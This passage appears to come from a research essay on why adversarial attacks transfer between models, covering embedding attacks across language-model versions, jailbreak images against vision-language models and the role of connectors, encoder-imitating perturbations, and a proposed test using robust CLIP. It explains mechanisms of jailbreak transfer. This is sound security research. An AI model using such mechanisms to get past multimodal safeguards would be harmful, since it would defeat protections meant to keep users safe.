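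They found a similar contrast in language models. Attacks on the internal values that represent words rarely transferred between independently developed models, but often transferred between 13 versions of one model with different amounts of further training. Representations of the same text had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between those versions and below 0.05 between the independent models. A second measure, which ignores rotations, was above 0.99 for the related versions but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. This is consistent with the proof, because two models' representations can have the same shape but be rotated relative to each other.

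Gupta and colleagues apply the idea to jailbreak images by treating text as the data of a vision-language model. They see an image as closer to a direct change to the language model's internal values, because the connector passes it on in that form. Text jailbreaks transferred between 16 such models, though with success rates from 0% to 100%. The researchers also compared the models on 100 pictures and found that no two had similar values just after the connector. When they skipped the encoder and connector and optimised those values directly for the language model, the attacks transferred.

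This evidence makes the connector a likely reason for the failures, and fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding about training the connector separately. But the proof doesn't by itself show that image attacks should fail to transfer. A perturbed photograph changes the input, so two vision-language models that computed the same function of images and text would be equally vulnerable to it. The failures mean that the models respond differently to unusual images, and the proof doesn't explain why. Gupta and colleagues studied only models with connectors, and they acknowledge that real networks differ by more than rotations.

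Zhang and colleagues' perturbations also pass through a victim model's encoder and whatever follows it, yet they transfer, probably because they only have to imitate the encoder's response to an ordinary picture. Each vision-language model has learned to interpret such responses. If a perturbation makes the encoder respond to a photograph of one person roughly as it would to a photograph of another, the rest of the model will interpret that response as showing the second person, however the model arranges its internal values. A jailbreak image instead has to produce an unusual output whose effect depends on one particular connector and language model.

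On this explanation, misperception transfers because different encoders respond similarly to the perturbation and each model has learned what that response normally represents. The victim model must have learned the target concept, so Zhang and colleagues are right that concepts matter. But the pixel pattern that triggers the response could be a likeness of the target, a few letters or something no person would recognise.

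### Robust encoders as a test

The classifier experiments offer some evidence that visible features help attacks transfer to CLIP. Springer and colleagues' targeted attacks on CLIP succeeded far more often when the surrogate had some adversarial training, which presumably made the perturbations more recognisable. But such a surrogate also relies on fewer fragile patterns specific to it, so it's unclear whether recognisability caused the improvement.

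Zhang and colleagues' paper is on the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, but there seems to be no published reply that tests their inference. Robust CLIP would make such a test possible because, as Croce and colleagues point out, an encoder trained without labels can directly replace the ordinary one in a vision-language model. Researchers could build two victim models with the same connector and language model, one with ordinary CLIP and one with robust CLIP, and test both on the same photographs, perturbed using other ordinary CLIP models.

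If the perturbations contain enough of the target's visible features, the victims with ordinary and robust CLIP should both recognize the target, since robust CLIP responds to such features at least as much as ordinary CLIP does. If only the victim with ordinary CLIP recognizes it, the perturbations depend mainly on patterns that robust CLIP is trained not to respond to. Perturbations from standard surrogates have transferred poorly to robust classifiers, which suggests the second outcome. The perturbation budget would need to be well above the 4/255 used to train the robust encoder. Otherwise, the perturbations might fail only because they are small enough for the encoder to resist.
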